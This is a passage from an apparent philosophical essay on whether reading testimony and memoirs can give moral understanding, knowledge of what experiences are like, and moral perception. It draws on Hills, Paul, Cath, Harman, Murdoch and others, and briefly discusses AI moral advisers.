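Sliwa answers that this exaggerates how much people learn by agreeing. If a doctor tells a layperson and another doctor that a friend died of "small cell carcinoma", both believe the same sentence, but the layperson learns only that it was cancer and not a car crash, while the second doctor also learns which lung cancer it was. Speakers can also lack the words for what they know. Before "stalking" became a common term in the early 1990s, a victim might have known very well how someone was wronging her without being able to convey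 it fully. Sliwa still thinks that Eleanor could come to understand why eating meat is wrong if she and Mary talked about it for several weeks.

Croce (2019), in *Moral Understanding, Testimony, and Moral Exemplarity*, is not convinced that being told the reasons is enough to understand why something is wrong. He imagines that Emily, an ethics scholar, tells Peter, a first-year student, that plagiarism is wrong because it is a form of stealing. She goes through all the reasons people might give and explains how something can be stolen when nothing material is missing. Peter could trust her and remember all of it without seeing what plagiarism has to do with stealing. Croce compares him to a patient who knows from his doctor why acid reflux can make asthma worse, but didn't follow the explanation.

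Sliwa could reply that Peter does not yet know what Emily told him. But then knowing it includes seeing the connection, which Hills and Grimm said was missing. The two sides would disagree about what to call Peter's problem, but they would largely agree that Emily still has to get him to see the connection. Telling him more may or may not achieve that.

The dispute matters more in Sliwa's example of Samir, who dislikes his best friend's new boyfriend. Samir sees that honesty might protect his friend but might also damage the friendship, and he can't decide which counts for more. Someone he trusts tells him, correctly, that the reasons for honesty are weightier. Sliwa says Samir now understands why he should tell the truth, although he needed someone else to make the crucial inference.

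Jones and Schroeter describe a similar person but reach a different verdict. A union member knows that solidarity with her fellow members is a reason to strike now, but she doesn't understand why it outweighs the other considerations, so she has to take it on authority that it does. Jones and Schroeter say that she won't be able to decide correctly in similar but somewhat different cases, so she will have to keep asking. The same is probably true of Samir. If the next friend is more fragile and the next boyfriend merely dull, he may well need to call for advice again.

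### What the listener brings

In many everyday cases, hearing the reason is enough to understand why. Croce's example is someone who says he must leave Rome today because he has a wedding in London tomorrow. Anyone who understands the words understands why he has to go. To explain this, Croce borrows the philosopher Kenneth Boyd's distinction between the information that understanding requires and the grasp of how that information fits together. Speakers can pass on only the information, but when the connection is easy to see, listeners grasp it as soon as they understand the words.

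Other connections are easy only for people with the right background. Emily's one sentence might be enough for Peter if he already had a clear idea of intellectual property. Some things, like the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, take long effort to understand whatever anyone says. Croce concludes that testimony can convey understanding in the easier cases, even if understanding is more than a large amount of knowledge.

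Boyd (2019), in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, looks more closely at how this works for moral questions. Boyd calls testimony "cooperative" when the listener's earlier thinking plays a significant part in what she comes to understand. In one example, a girl called Sarah knows that she shouldn't hit her sister, because it hurts her. She hasn't thought about her brother in this way, and when she hits him over a toy, her mother tells her that this is just as wrong as hitting her sister. In another, Sascha thinks it is wrong to eat intelligent animals and is about to eat cuttlefish when his sister tells him that cuttlefish are really smart. Both listeners fit the new information into a set of connected reasons they already have.

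He also argues that the speaker does more than prompt the listener to think. Sarah's understanding still depends partly on her mother's word, because if she stopped trusting her mother on moral questions, she would drop the belief about her brother and lose the understanding that came with it.

Boyd's examples make it plausible that testimony can extend understanding, but only a little beyond what a person already understands. He grants that Sarah's reasons are too far removed from lying for a remark about lying to her brother to work the same way. The daughter's reading could quite often extend her understanding by this small amount. If she already understands why it would be wrong to trick her father into signing a contract, a single sentence in a memoir might show her that telling him the care home is a hotel would be wrong for the same reason.

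### Acting on a reason one doesn't grasp

People often have to act before they understand. Hills thinks that someone who has learned a reason only from testimony cannot act for that reason in the way that gives an action moral worth. Jones and Schroeter think that she can, and that groups could hardly make decisions together otherwise.

Jones and Schroeter give the example of a committee hiring a philosopher. Its members agreed that excellence in philosophy is a central criterion. The philosophers argue that one candidate is clearly the best, but a dean from another field can't see it and threatens to block the appointment. He believes he is being conscientious. Jones and Schroeter think he should have trusted the philosophers, and that he could then have supported the candidate because her work was excellent, even though he had only their word for it. They expect the same problem with moral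 questions, especially when powerful people assume that any reason they can't appreciate must be a bad one.

Jones and Schroeter report an objection from Tobias Steinig that a person who gives reasons is arguing or teaching and no longer testifying. They reply that whether it is still testimony depends on what the listener's belief is based on afterwards. If she sees for herself how the reason supports the conclusion, she has learned from the speaker and no longer relies on the speaker's authority. If she doesn't, it is still testimony, and there are many cases in between.

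This is a good defence of the daughter's brother, who lives abroad and might reasonably support her decision for reasons he only half appreciates, but it doesn't make him wise about their father. Jones and Schroeter themselves agree with Hills that virtue requires understanding and that testimony cannot transfer understanding.

### Telling and showing

In *Moral testimony: transmission versus propagation* (2019), Hills distinguishes two ways of teaching. Transmission is ordinary learning from testimony, and it produces secondhand knowledge. Propagation produces firsthand knowledge, which rests on the pupil's own grasp of the grounds but doesn't require her to have lived through anything herself.

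Landes, Voinea and Uszkai draw the same distinction in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*. In their example, Sonja and Rahij are wondering whether to go for a walk. Rahij could tell Sonja that it is raining, and she could take his word for it. Or he could point at the window, so that she turns and sees the rain. She learns the same fact either way, but if she later finds out that Rahij is unreliable, she has a reason to doubt it only if she took his word.

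A speaker doesn't need to know something to get someone else to see it for herself. In another example, Rahij likes to joke that Sonja has messed up the statistics in her latest paper. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. This matters a great deal for reading, because the daughter mostly can't tell which writers are reliable. If a self-serving memoir leads her to notice that she has been counting her own convenience as her father's safety, the writer's unreliability doesn't matter.

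But propagation takes work, and it can teach people only what they are able to see for themselves. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) argues that readers of philosophy can appreciate a forceful argument without trusting its author, but that this takes more effort than accepting testimony, so many publications propagate little or nothing. The same is presumably true of memoirs that people read without much effort.

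Landes and colleagues apply the distinction to artificial moral advisers, AI systems that people would consult to become morally better. An "authority machine" tells its user to order the vegan pizza instead of the steak, while an "inspiration machine" might ask why someone would choose the pizza. They worry that people who simply follow instructions will lose their moral skills, much as drivers who rely on navigation apps are slow to learn their way around. If the adviser then stopped working, its users would be no better at moral decisions than before, and possibly worse. They therefore favour a "Socratic" adviser, an idea from Lara and Deckers, which questions people about their views.

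Landes and colleagues recognise that the wording of advice doesn't determine how people will use it. People can take "Are you sure you want the steak?" as an order, or treat a flat assertion as something to argue with. The adviser needs enough standing for people to take its suggestions seriously, but not so much that they just obey, and this may be difficult to achieve. Since people in the experiments by Landes, Francis and Everett followed bare recommendations about as readily as reasoned ones, many users might treat an inspiration machine as an authority anyway.

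### Practising on written cases

Hills says that people develop understanding through practice. Readers can use a book to practise all six of the abilities she describes, without having to make a real decision such as moving a parent. These abilities involve following explanations, giving them, and working out what follows from a reason in a slightly different case.

The daughter could read each account as far as the decision, stop to work out what the writer should do and why, and then read on and compare. She could also change a detail, so that the mother in the story has no money or the son lives next door, and ask whether the explanation still holds. A hundred accounts would give her far more of this practice than her own family could. (Defenders of literature make a similar case for novels.) Mathematics students do much the same with textbook exercises, which is largely how they come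 to see what Grimm's imagined listener could not.

Accepting some verdicts on trust first might even help her. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* points out that someone who is ignorant of a moral truth has no understanding of it to lose by taking another person's word. The post also suggests that understanding is probably easier to reach from knowledge than from ignorance. Looking for the reason behind a reliable verdict is easier than looking for the verdict and the reason together.

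The main difficulty is that nobody has checked the writers' explanations. The solutions at the back of a mathematics book are nearly always right, but a memoirist's explanation may be an excuse that she has come to believe. Hills's account requires the right explanation, and a reader who gets good at predicting the explanations carers give may not have learned which ones are right. The daughter has some protection against this, because the writers disagree. If two of them faced similar choices and gave incompatible reasons, either one is mistaken or the cases differ in some way that matters, and she gets good practice from trying to work out which is true. But if nearly all the writers overlooked the same thing, she would probably learn to overlook it in new cases too.

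The practice may also be narrow. In *Moral expertise*, Jones and Schroeter (2012) argue that moral expertise typically has several strands and is limited to particular domains. In their later article, they doubt that someone who understands justice in public life will automatically understand it within a family. So the daughter's exercises might make her much better at thinking about care homes but no better at thinking about money or marriage. Moving one parent would presumably have the same limitation, so this hardly favours experience.

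How much readers would improve is an empirical question, and most people don't pause to think a case through for themselves before reading on. But Hills's account doesn't rule out that readers could improve this way.

If the exercises did work, it would be slightly misleading to say that the books had passed on understanding, because they would have passed on cases and explanations and caused the reader to practise. Boyd makes a related distinction between a source of understanding and a mere cause of it, which might be a smack on the head. A well-chosen set of cases is a much better cause, because their content guides the reader's thinking.

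The argument from secondhand knowledge depends on blurring this distinction. According to Premise 3, reports and depictions cannot "supply" everything that wisdom requires. If supplying something means transmitting it, Hills gives good grounds for thinking that text cannot supply understanding, at least when the connections are hard to see. But the conclusion is that text alone cannot make anyone wise, and a book that made someone wise by getting her to think would be a counterexample. Defending that conclusion by appeal to understanding requires the stronger claim that text cannot cause people to understand. Hills's view doesn't support this claim, and she uses the term "propagation" for the way teachers cause understanding in their students.

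The word "alone" poses a harder problem for a defender of books. Sliwa holds that moral testimony builds on the understanding people already have and cannot create it from nothing. Boyd's listeners all start with reasons of their own. Sarah can understand why she shouldn't hit her brother because she already knows that hitting her sister hurts. She probably didn't learn what hurting is from her mother's explanations, and she probably couldn't have learned it from a book.

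## Knowing what an experience is like without having had it

Most people know what it is like to be hurt because they have been hurt. The daughter is reading about experiences she has not had, such as driving home without her father, or waking in a room she doesn't recognise, as he would. Many philosophers think that no description can teach her what these are like, and they usually begin their argument with a story about a scientist.

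### Mary, Vegemite and parenthood

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a woman named Mary who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision from books and a black-and-white television. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, it seems obvious that she learns what it is like to see red. Jackson used the story to argue that not all facts are physical, but it matters here because all Mary's reading had not taught her what seeing red is like.

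Lewis (1988), in *What Experience Teaches*, argues that when Mary first sees red, she gains abilities to remember, imagine and recognise the experience, rather than a new fact. His example is Vegemite, a yeasty Australian spread that he had never tasted. Someone who has tasted it can recall the taste, imagine Vegemite ice cream, and notice when something else tastes similar. Lewis thinks lessons give people information but not these abilities. For much the same reason, Hills doubts that testimony can pass on moral understanding. Lewis did allow that magic or future neuroscience might give someone the abilities without the experience.

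Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, applies the lesson to some of the largest decisions people make. She calls an experience "epistemically transformative" if a person can't know what it is like until she has had it. Paul thinks that having a first child is such an experience, and argues as follows:

1. To choose rationally, a person must estimate roughly how good or bad each possible outcome would be and how likely it is, and then pick the option with the best expected result.
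2. People are supposed to decide whether to have a child mainly by thinking about what it would be like for them.
3. Nobody can know what it is like to have a child before having one.
4. Someone who doesn't know what an experience is like can't estimate its value for her, even roughly.
5. So nobody can rationally choose to have a first child, or rationally choose not to, on the basis of what it would be like.

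Paul doesn't think it is wrong to have children or to remain childless. People could also decide rationally on other grounds, as farmers once did when they needed more hands. But she rejects the obvious ways of defending the ordinary approach. Looking after a niece is too different from having one's own child, partly because it doesn't cause the same hormonal changes. Comparisons don't help someone who has had no similar experience. Telling a person that Vegemite tastes a bit like Marmite is no use if she has never tasted Marmite.

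Paul argues that someone who has never tasted Vegemite can list "delicious" and "disgusting" as possible outcomes but still wouldn't know how delicious or how disgusting it might be. Playing safe doesn't avoid this problem, because even a cautious rule, such as choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, requires her to compare the outcomes.

The daughter is not choosing mainly on the basis of what the move would be like for her, but she has to give some weight to what it would be like for her father, and she will never have that experience. A new parent at least finds out afterwards what having a child is like, so if Paul's fourth step is right, the daughter seems to be in an even worse position than the parent.

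### Gold, silver and bronze

People nevertheless keep trying to tell each other what experiences are like. Karl Marlantes, who fought in Vietnam, wrote *What It Is Like to Go to War* partly for young people who might have to fight and politicians who might send them. Cath (2018), in *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony*, doubts that such efforts are pointless. He also mentions Nancy Sherman, a philosopher who has never been to war but has interviewed hundreds of veterans. Sherman surely knows what war is like better than someone who has never thought about it.

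Cath begins with the phrase "knows what it is like", which works much like "knows where the best coffee is". Someone who knows where the best coffee is knows a true answer to a question. Someone who knows what war is like should likewise know an answer, such as "this is a way it feels to go to war", and people can learn such answers from books. But it also matters how they know the answer. Suppose a friend shows Mary a photo of the inside of a café in Norwich, a city she has never visited, and says that it serves the best flat white there. Mary now has an answer, but she couldn't use it to find the café.

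Cath therefore distinguishes three grades of knowledge. In each of them, a person knows of some way of feeling that it is a way it feels to go to war. The grades differ in how she knows this:

- Gold: her concept of that way of feeling originated in directly attending to how her own experiences of going to war felt.
- Silver: she has not been to war, and her concept originated in directly attending to how other experiences of her own felt, which were distinct from going to war but relevantly similar.
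- Bronze: she knows it in some other way, which does not draw on how her own experiences felt.

Cath illustrates silver with an ambulance officer who has never been to war but has dealt with badly injured, traumatised and sometimes violent people. When she reads Marlantes or Sherman, she can learn which of her own memories resemble a soldier's experiences, and use those memories to think about what war feels like.

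Suppose three people read a memoir by a man who looked after his mother when she had dementia. In one chapter, she asks him all evening when her husband, who died years ago, is coming home. One reader cared for her own mother and remembers evenings like that. She has gold-standard knowledge of what such an evening is like, though she didn't get it from the book. Another reader has never cared for anyone with dementia, but he brought up twins and has answered the same question many times on very little sleep. He also once hid bad news from someone he loved. He learns from the memoir how these memories bear on the son's evening, and so gains silver-standard knowledge of what it was like.

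The last reader is a student who needs material for an essay. She notes that carers often feel exhausted and guilty, and that they are sometimes angry and then ashamed of it. She knows all of this but doesn't connect it with anything she has felt, so she has bronze. She could improve on this quite easily, because she has presumably been tired and has probably snapped at somebody. So human readers must rarely have only bronze. The same reader can also have silver about a carer's shame and bronze about his grief.

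Knowledge also varies within a grade. Someone who has read only about soldiers' guilt and shame knows less than someone who has also read about their comradeship and elation. Silver-grade knowledge is better when the reader's own experiences are more like the one she is reading about.

Cath uses these distinctions to reply to Paul. If "knowing what it is like" means gold, then it is trivially true that nobody knows what it is like to have a child before having one. But then it is doubtful that people need that knowledge to roughly estimate the experience's value, since a lot of silver might be enough. If the phrase means silver, people probably do need the knowledge, but some can have it in advance. Cath suspects that Paul's argument works only if the phrase changes meaning partway through. *Expecting the Unexpected* also argues that resemblances between experiences give partial knowledge,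 which is often enough for a rational estimate.

Paul says that babysitting isn't similar enough to parenthood, and she could answer that nothing else in a childless person's life is either. That may be true of some people. But this answer depends on how close the resemblance is, and even the Marmite example suggests that resemblances can help, since someone who has eaten Marmite learns quite a lot from hearing that Vegemite is similar.

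### Building an experience out of parts

Kind (2020), in *What Imagination Teaches*, describes what she calls imaginative scaffolding, in which people start with experiences they have had and add, remove or change parts to imagine one they have not had. Kind thinks that skilled imaginers can sometimes reach experiences radically different from their own this way, and that imagination is almost as good a way to learn as experience.

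To imagine the drive home from the care home, the daughter might start with the drive home after leaving someone at an airport. She would take away the expectation that the person will come back and add the guilt she once felt when she let her father down. If several memoirists say they felt relief first, she can add that too, though she probably wouldn't have thought of it herself.

Scaffolding works only when the new experience shares parts with experiences a person has already had. Cath (2024), in *Knowing What It Is Like*, explains that some experiences, perhaps including seeing red, may be simple and share no parts with any others. If seeing red is like this, Mary can't use scaffolding to learn what it is like, however much she reads. Kind thinks it is unclear whether any experiences are this simple. Even if some are, war, grief and looking after a parent contain feelings most adults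 have had, such as fear, boredom, tenderness and tiredness. Mary's case is therefore a poor guide to what people can learn from a memoir.

Having had an experience also doesn't guarantee that a person can imagine it well. Cath compares a man who has often looked around a certain room with a woman who has only seen a photo of it. Normally he would be better at imagining looking around the room. But if he has severe aphantasia, which leaves people unable to form mental images, and she is very good at visual imagination, she may be better at it. Memories also fade. A carer who got through a bad year by thinking about it as little as possible could presumably end up with a vaguer idea of it than an attentive reader has.

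### How imagining goes wrong

In his 2024 book, Cath also considers several reasons to doubt that people can learn much this way. One is that trying to seems arrogant. In 2017, chief executives in Australia slept outdoors to raise money for homeless people, and some of them put on virtual reality headsets that simulated homelessness. Critics called this tone deaf and pointed out that the executives knew the simulation would end soon and could take the headsets off. Cath agrees that claiming to have had someone else's experience would be absurd, but claiming to know partly what it is like is more modest. He thinks people sometimes have a duty to seek this partial knowledge, for example if their partner lives with a disability.

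The reader's own experiences may also be too different from the one described to help in imagining it. Paul discusses a blind saxophonist who could have surgery to gain sight. Cath accepts that the saxophonist may have no basis for imagining what seeing would be like, but doubts that the gap is usually so large for complex experiences.

People also react differently to the same event. Someone who enjoys caving may have no idea what caving is like for a friend with claustrophobia. A white person who tries a simulation of minor racist insults might conclude that they aren't so bad, because she lacks the past experience that shapes how their usual targets interpret and feel them.

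Finally, a person may know what a new experience would be like if they have already experienced its parts. Cath has never eaten a kiwifruit while walking down Sydney Road, but he has done both separately and thinks he knows fairly well what doing them together would be like. He can't say the same about doing this during a psychedelic experience, because he has never taken psychedelic drugs.

This last problem is serious for the daughter. She might imagine her father's first morning in the home by remembering how it felt to wake up in a hotel. But a hotel guest remembers within seconds where she is, while the father may not, and losing his memory may change the rest of the experience about as much as a drug would. A memoir can't remove this difficulty, but it can show her that the hotel is a bad comparison. Cath thinks testimony is useful for catching such mistakes.

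The hundred accounts she has read are limited because they were written by people who had moved a parent, none of whom had been moved themselves. These writers have gold knowledge of what it is like to be the son or daughter, but at best silver knowledge of what it is like to be the parent. She would do well to look for something written by a person with dementia.

### Taking up someone's point of view

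Faulkner (2021), in *Communicating your point of view*, denies that bronze is knowledge of what an experience is like. He thinks such knowledge is essentially tied to a subjective point of view, because it rests on facts that a person can see only from that point of view.

Faulkner uses this to explain why people can't acquire the knowledge just by trusting a speaker. When a physicist tells a layperson that E = mc², the layperson can know it on her authority without understanding the proof. Faulkner thinks this works because the physicist could set out her grounds, or direct him to them, and in principle he could use them to know the equation for himself. Someone who has given birth can't set out her grounds in the same way. Once she puts them into words, they become a description that anyone could consider from outside, and they lose what made them her grounds.

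Faulkner still thinks people can usefully describe their experiences to others. When they do, they expect listeners to take what they say as true and then try to imagine the situation from their point of view. A listener who manages this gets the same kind of knowledge that the speaker has. Faulkner doesn't rank knowledge based on experience above knowledge based on imagination, though he thinks it is much harder to get the knowledge by imagining.

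This resembles Hills's distinction between transmitting a belief and propagating it. The writer supplies a description, and the reader has to do something with it before she knows what the writer knows. Cath, too, says that testimony can transmit bronze but can only help people reach silver. The two philosophers disagree about whether bronze counts, but they agree that the student collecting material for her essay is missing something, and that a more careful description might not give it to her.

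### Trusting people about what is worth having

In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) replies to Paul that parenthood is not so hard to imagine. Before she had a child, Harman sometimes had parental feelings for a sister seven years younger, and she had watched a close friend with a baby and loved the baby herself. When she became a mother, it felt much as she had expected. Harman then argues that even someone who can't imagine an experience may be able to find out whether it is worth having.

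Suppose, however, that Paul is right about what people can imagine. Harman describes a mysterious box that many people have opened. They all say it gave them an amazing experience, unlike anything they had expected, and they seem to be living more fulfilling lives. Harman thinks she could know that opening the box would be good without having any idea what it would be like, and could rationally choose to open it. If everyone who had opened it had seemed less happy ever since, she could rationally leave it shut.

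A woman called Cecile has never been a parent, and she can't picture the unconditional love or the exhaustion that parents describe. But her friends can tell her what they have gained and lost by having children, and someone she trusts might tell her that most people with her personality and circumstances find their lives richer for it. If she decides based on what they tell her, her decision is rational, even if it turns out badly.

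Paul had already imagined a version of this, in which Sally has always thought a child would make her happy but decides against having one only because parents are, on average, less satisfied. Paul finds it bizarre that Sally would ignore her own feelings about something so personal. *Reply to Symposiasts* discusses the choice of whether to become a vampire. Being a vampire seems disgusting to someone who isn't one, but those who know say it is wonderful. When a person can't assess the experience for herself, her gut feeling may conflict with expert testimony.

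One reason to distrust the vampires is that becoming a vampire may have changed what they care about. Harman raises a similar worry about parents. She imagines a fourteen-year-old who reasons that if she has a baby now, she will love it and be glad she had it, so she should have one. This is bad reasoning, although "I'll be glad I studied" is a good reason to study for an exam. A student already cares about the exam, but the girl doesn't yet love the baby. Her future love would make it reasonable for her to be glad she had it, even if having it had made her life worse. So when parents say that their lives are better for having had children, they may only mean that they wouldn't want to be without their children.

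Harman's solution is to ask what the judgement is based on. If a mother's main reason is that otherwise her son wouldn't exist, Cecile should give her verdict less weight. If the mother has thought about what she gained and lost, and what her life would have been like without children, this worry gives Cecile no reason to doubt her. Some parents separate the two questions very well. A woman who had a son as a teenager can be glad that she has him and still say that having him was a bad choice.

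The daughter can ask the same thing about her reading. People who moved a parent have to live with the decision, which gives them a different but probably strong reason to approve of it. A writer who describes what her own mother lost, and what the last winter at home was like, helps the daughter more than one who says only that she is at peace with the decision. There is also some experimental evidence that people can predict how much they will enjoy an experience better from a stranger's report than by imagining it themselves.

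Harman seems right that testimony can make a choice rational. But Cecile gets rather little from it. She knows she should open the box the way Eleanor knows she shouldn't eat meat, but she wouldn't be much help to a friend who had opened it and was struggling.

### How much does good judgement need?

These philosophers mostly discuss what people can know about experiences they haven't had, and say less about how much people need to know to judge well. Suppose a family judge who has no children must decide whether a mother may move with her two young sons to a city five hours from their father. The judge needs to know how the move would affect all four of them, and how badly. She can gain much of this as bronze knowledge from the parents, from reports and from research on other families.

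Paul would say that the judge may know that losing daily contact is painful without knowing how painful. But people can convey intensity by comparison. If a father turned down a much better job so that he could collect his sons from school, the judge can tell something about how much those afternoons matter to him. She has also missed people she loved, so she has a similar experience to draw on.

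A judge with children has gold knowledge of what parenthood is like for her, but the case depends partly on what the separation would be like for this father. Only he can have gold knowledge of that, and he doesn't have it yet. Her experience gives her silver knowledge, perhaps better than her childless colleague's. It could also mislead her if her own divorce was easy and she assumes other people's will be too.

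If good judgement required gold-standard knowledge of what an experience is like, which comes only from having it, nobody could judge well about other people. Nor could anyone judge well about her own decisions on anything new, since she would gain that knowledge only after deciding. A man of eighty who had never lost anyone close to him would be unable to judge well how to prepare for his wife's death, however wisely he had lived. Aristotle's praise of experience surely doesn't imply this. So when the argument from secondhand knowledge says that a wise person must know what the relevant experiences are like, it should require less than gold-standard knowledge.

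Bronze is probably enough for some decisions. A doctor who has never been ill can choose well between two treatments without imagining the nausea if she knows how many patients each one helps, how many find the side effects unbearable, and how many would make the same choice again.

She may need more than this when she talks to a patient. She can learn from a book that people take in very little after hearing bad news. But no book covers everything a patient might do, and one day a man responds to his diagnosis by asking whether the car park closes at six. If she can imagine sitting in his chair, she may realise he wants to get out of the room. Although she has never been ill, she has waited for bad news and wanted to get away from people who were being kind to her. On Silver's account, she can work out things nobody has told her, much as the abilities Hills describes let people handle new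 moral cases.

The doctor could guess wrong, but she can ask him. *Why There Are Some Things You Can Only Know If You've Been Pregnant*, a post on the blog Justice Everywhere, similarly recommends that people who have never been pregnant get feedback from people who have when they argue about the ethics of pregnancy, and that they expect to find the experience hard to grasp. The judge can question the father, too. Someone who has only a memoir can't question its author, but she can read another memoir.

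Good judgement about other people's lives therefore seems to require a great deal of bronze knowledge and at least some silver. Text can supply bronze knowledge directly, and it can help a reader towards silver knowledge provided she has experiences of her own to start from.

A reader with no such experiences would be limited to bronze. She could still learn a lot, including what people dread, what they would give up to avoid it, and which things turned out to be easier than they had feared. Harman's boxes suggest that she could often use this knowledge to make rational recommendations. But when a memoirist compared guilt to a weight on the chest, she would not know what either feels like. She would probably do best in situations that many people have described, and worse in those that nobody has, unless words alone can teach her enough about how experiences are related to work out the rest.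 This may be possible, since people who have been blind from birth know a good deal about colour.

No human reader is in this position, so the need to know what experiences are like is a weaker objection to learning from books than Mary's case makes it seem. The daughter has been lost, tired and ashamed, and she can draw on those experiences when she reads. But before she can imagine what her father is feeling when he refuses to look at the brochure, she has to notice that he is frightened.

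## Noticing what matters: concepts and perception formed by a life

The daughter can define "frightened", but she may still miss the fear in her father when he pushes the brochure away and says the food looks terrible. Similarly, people who agree on a definition of "cruel" or "sexist" can differ greatly in how well they spot cruelty or sexism, and someone who never spots it gets little use out of knowing that it is wrong.

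### Peter and the housing co-op

In a 1999 article, the philosopher Karen Jones describes Peter, who has lived in a cooperative house for two years. As Wiland (1999) retells the story in a review, the house admits new members only by unanimous vote, and the others have several times turned down men they found sexist. Peter is devoted to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it. *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege* (Chamberlain 2024) quotes Jones's description of how Peter can pick out blatant cases, and sometimes a subtler one when somebody explains it, but can't work out how to apply the word "sexist" to the next subtle case. He moves out because he thinks it would be irresponsible simply to trust his housemates' judgement, but Jones thinks he should have believed the women in the house.

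Jones takes sexism to be morally unjustified differentiation between the sexes. Peter could agree and would still have to tell which differences in treatment are unjustified. Wiland suggests that Peter needs only the plain fact, from his housemates, that an applicant treats women differently, and can then apply his own principle that this is usually wrong. Jones (1999), in *Reply to Wiland*, doubts that this would work, because almost all our norms for dealing with each other depend on gender. Peter would find different treatment everywhere, and would have to distinguish an applicant who merely holds doors for women out of old-fashioned manners from one who is asked a question by a woman and gives the answer to Peter.

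According to *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, a person can grasp the reasons behind a moral claim and still have to rely on other people's testimony, because he doesn't understand the moral property as it occurs in a particular kind of action. For example, he could presumably explain very well why sexism is wrong without understanding what makes a particular kind of action sexist.

It is hard to say whether trusting the women would have taught Peter to see sexism, since he never tried it. Chamberlain thinks that he would at least have a better chance of eventually understanding their verdicts if he accepted them. That seems right, because believing that the last applicant was sexist would give him a reason to go back over the interview and look for what he missed. Each verdict he accepts also gives him a labelled example, much like the X-rays that Sliwa's trainee takes to her supervisor.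 But the housemates interview few people, and "he was sexist" doesn't identify which part of an hour's conversation Peter should think about. He would learn faster if a housemate asked him whether he had noticed where the man looked when she brought up the rent.

Wiland would rather talk about advice than testimony. In his version, a housemate tells Peter that an applicant seemed a bit sexist and that it would be wisest to reject him, and Peter votes no. Jones replies that testimony can widen a person's understanding of what is valuable even when he can't act on it yet, and that this may help him act well later. Her reply matters more for Peter's education than for his vote, because if he only ever asked how to vote, he could vote well for years without getting any better at interviewing applicants.

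### Training the eye

A witness who sees a frustrated parent hit a child in a car park doesn't usually have to work out that it was cruel. McGrath (2025), in *What (if anything) is Moral Experience?*, uses this example to explain how moral perception might work. The act has a certain look, and in someone with the right moral education that look prompts the judgement that it was cruel. This account doesn't assume that people see cruelty the way they see colours. McGrath suggests that feeling draws attention to the right place, and even children of fifteen months look longer at a scene in which somebody's behaviour is off. Feeling may also help the viewer get from how the scene looks to the judgement. On this view, moral education trains and extends the early reaction that something is off.

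McGrath imagines what would happen without the feeling. Maria von Herbert had studied Kant's moral philosophy and wrote to him that she felt a vast emptiness and that nothing attracted her. McGrath supposes that she knew what morality requires and why, and compares her to Jackson's Mary in the black-and-white room. Maria partly lacks motivation, but McGrath thinks she is also limited in what she can know, because she no longer notices morally important things. McGrath allows that people can make justified moral judgements while feeling nothing, so feeling helps with noticing but isn't always necessary.

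If this is roughly right, Peter may be missing a small jolt of discomfort at the right moment, one his housemates have probably felt since they were girls. He has sat through the same interviews, but his own questions have never gone unanswered.

Books can certainly produce feelings. McGrath discusses an example of James Hutton's in which Wilma, who thinks that slavery could be justified if it produced enough happiness, reads *Roots* and changes her mind. Wilma is invented, but readers like her surely exist. It is less clear that a book gives its readers practice at noticing. A memoirist who writes that her father's hand shook when she put the brochure down has already picked out the hand from everything else in the room. The daughter learns what a shaking hand can mean, which is worth knowing, but she didn't have to find it. (Anyone who tests a language model on written dilemmas has the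 same difficulty.)

Some accounts leave more for the reader to work out. If a writer spends six chapters complaining that her father is stubborn, but also records that his refusals all come after dark, a reader may see what is wrong well before the writer does.

### The mother-in-law looks again

The best-known example of someone learning to see another person comes from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch. A mother-in-law, M, thinks her son has married beneath him. She behaves beautifully to his wife, D, but privately finds her vulgar and silly. Then M reflects that she may be snobbish and narrow-minded, and is certainly jealous, and decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see D as spontaneous rather than undignified, and high-spirited rather than noisy. Jamieson (2020), in *The Case of M and D in Context*, stresses that M gets no new information about D and treats her no differently.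 Murdoch specifies that M isn't deluding herself and has learned something.

M knew the dictionary meaning of "spontaneous" all along. The philosopher Stanley Cavell thought the example showed only a woman overcoming her snobbery in one case. Jamieson replies that M also improves her grasp of how being spontaneous differs from being undignified, which she can apply to other people. Murdoch's text gives this some support, since she says our concepts change as we look.

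Murdoch stipulates that M's second view of D is the truer one, but a real mother-in-law has no such guarantee. She might persuade herself that D was spontaneous because she wanted a quiet Christmas. M has some protection against this because she begins by doubting herself. Murdoch allows that it might also help M to talk to someone who knew D and whose way of describing people M could begin to understand. Peter needed something similar from his housemates.

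Murdoch thinks that this sort of change continues throughout life. A child might learn the word "love" from the nursery rhyme in which a lamb follows a girl to school. Jamieson points out that an adult has learned to tell love from obsession, and knows that an ex-boyfriend who follows a woman everywhere doesn't love her. Murdoch says that we have a different image of courage at forty from the one we had at twenty. She adds that as our understanding deepens, it moves towards "increasing privacy" and away from the public rules by which we first learned the word.

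### Can a moral concept be private?

Mason, in *Iris Murdoch, Privacy, and the Limits of Moral Testimony*, builds an argument on this last remark:

1. A hearer can gain moral knowledge from a speaker's word alone only if she shares the concepts the speaker uses.
2. Some moral concepts that are important to mature people are private, because their meaning depends on one person's history and on how that person understands it.
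3. There is no guarantee that anyone else can come to share such a concept, and simply taking the speaker's word is not a way of coming to share it.
4. So pure moral testimony cannot pass on some moral knowledge.

Most pessimists only object to relying on moral testimony, but Mason argues that testimony can't pass on some moral knowledge at all. Ordinary failures of testimony are easy to fix. Someone who is told that a seed is "from a sycamore" but has never heard of sycamores can ask what they are. If Eleanor thinks that vegetarians are people who avoid beef and eggs, her friend can correct her. But the parent of a teenager and the parent of a baby may mean quite different things by "parental love", because their ideas of it come from raising their own children, and neither can clear this up with a definition.

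Requiring speaker and hearer to share a concept looks too strict if it means that they must grasp it equally well. Sliwa's layperson learned less from the words "small cell carcinoma" than the doctor did, but he still learned something. Suppose a carer tells the daughter that letting her mother be angry with her was the most loving thing she did that year. The daughter may not understand "loving" as the carer does, but she still learns that the carer put up with the anger for her mother's sake and thinks she was right to. Because their concepts partly overlap, the daughter learns part of what the carer means, though she may miss what the carer most wanted to tell her.

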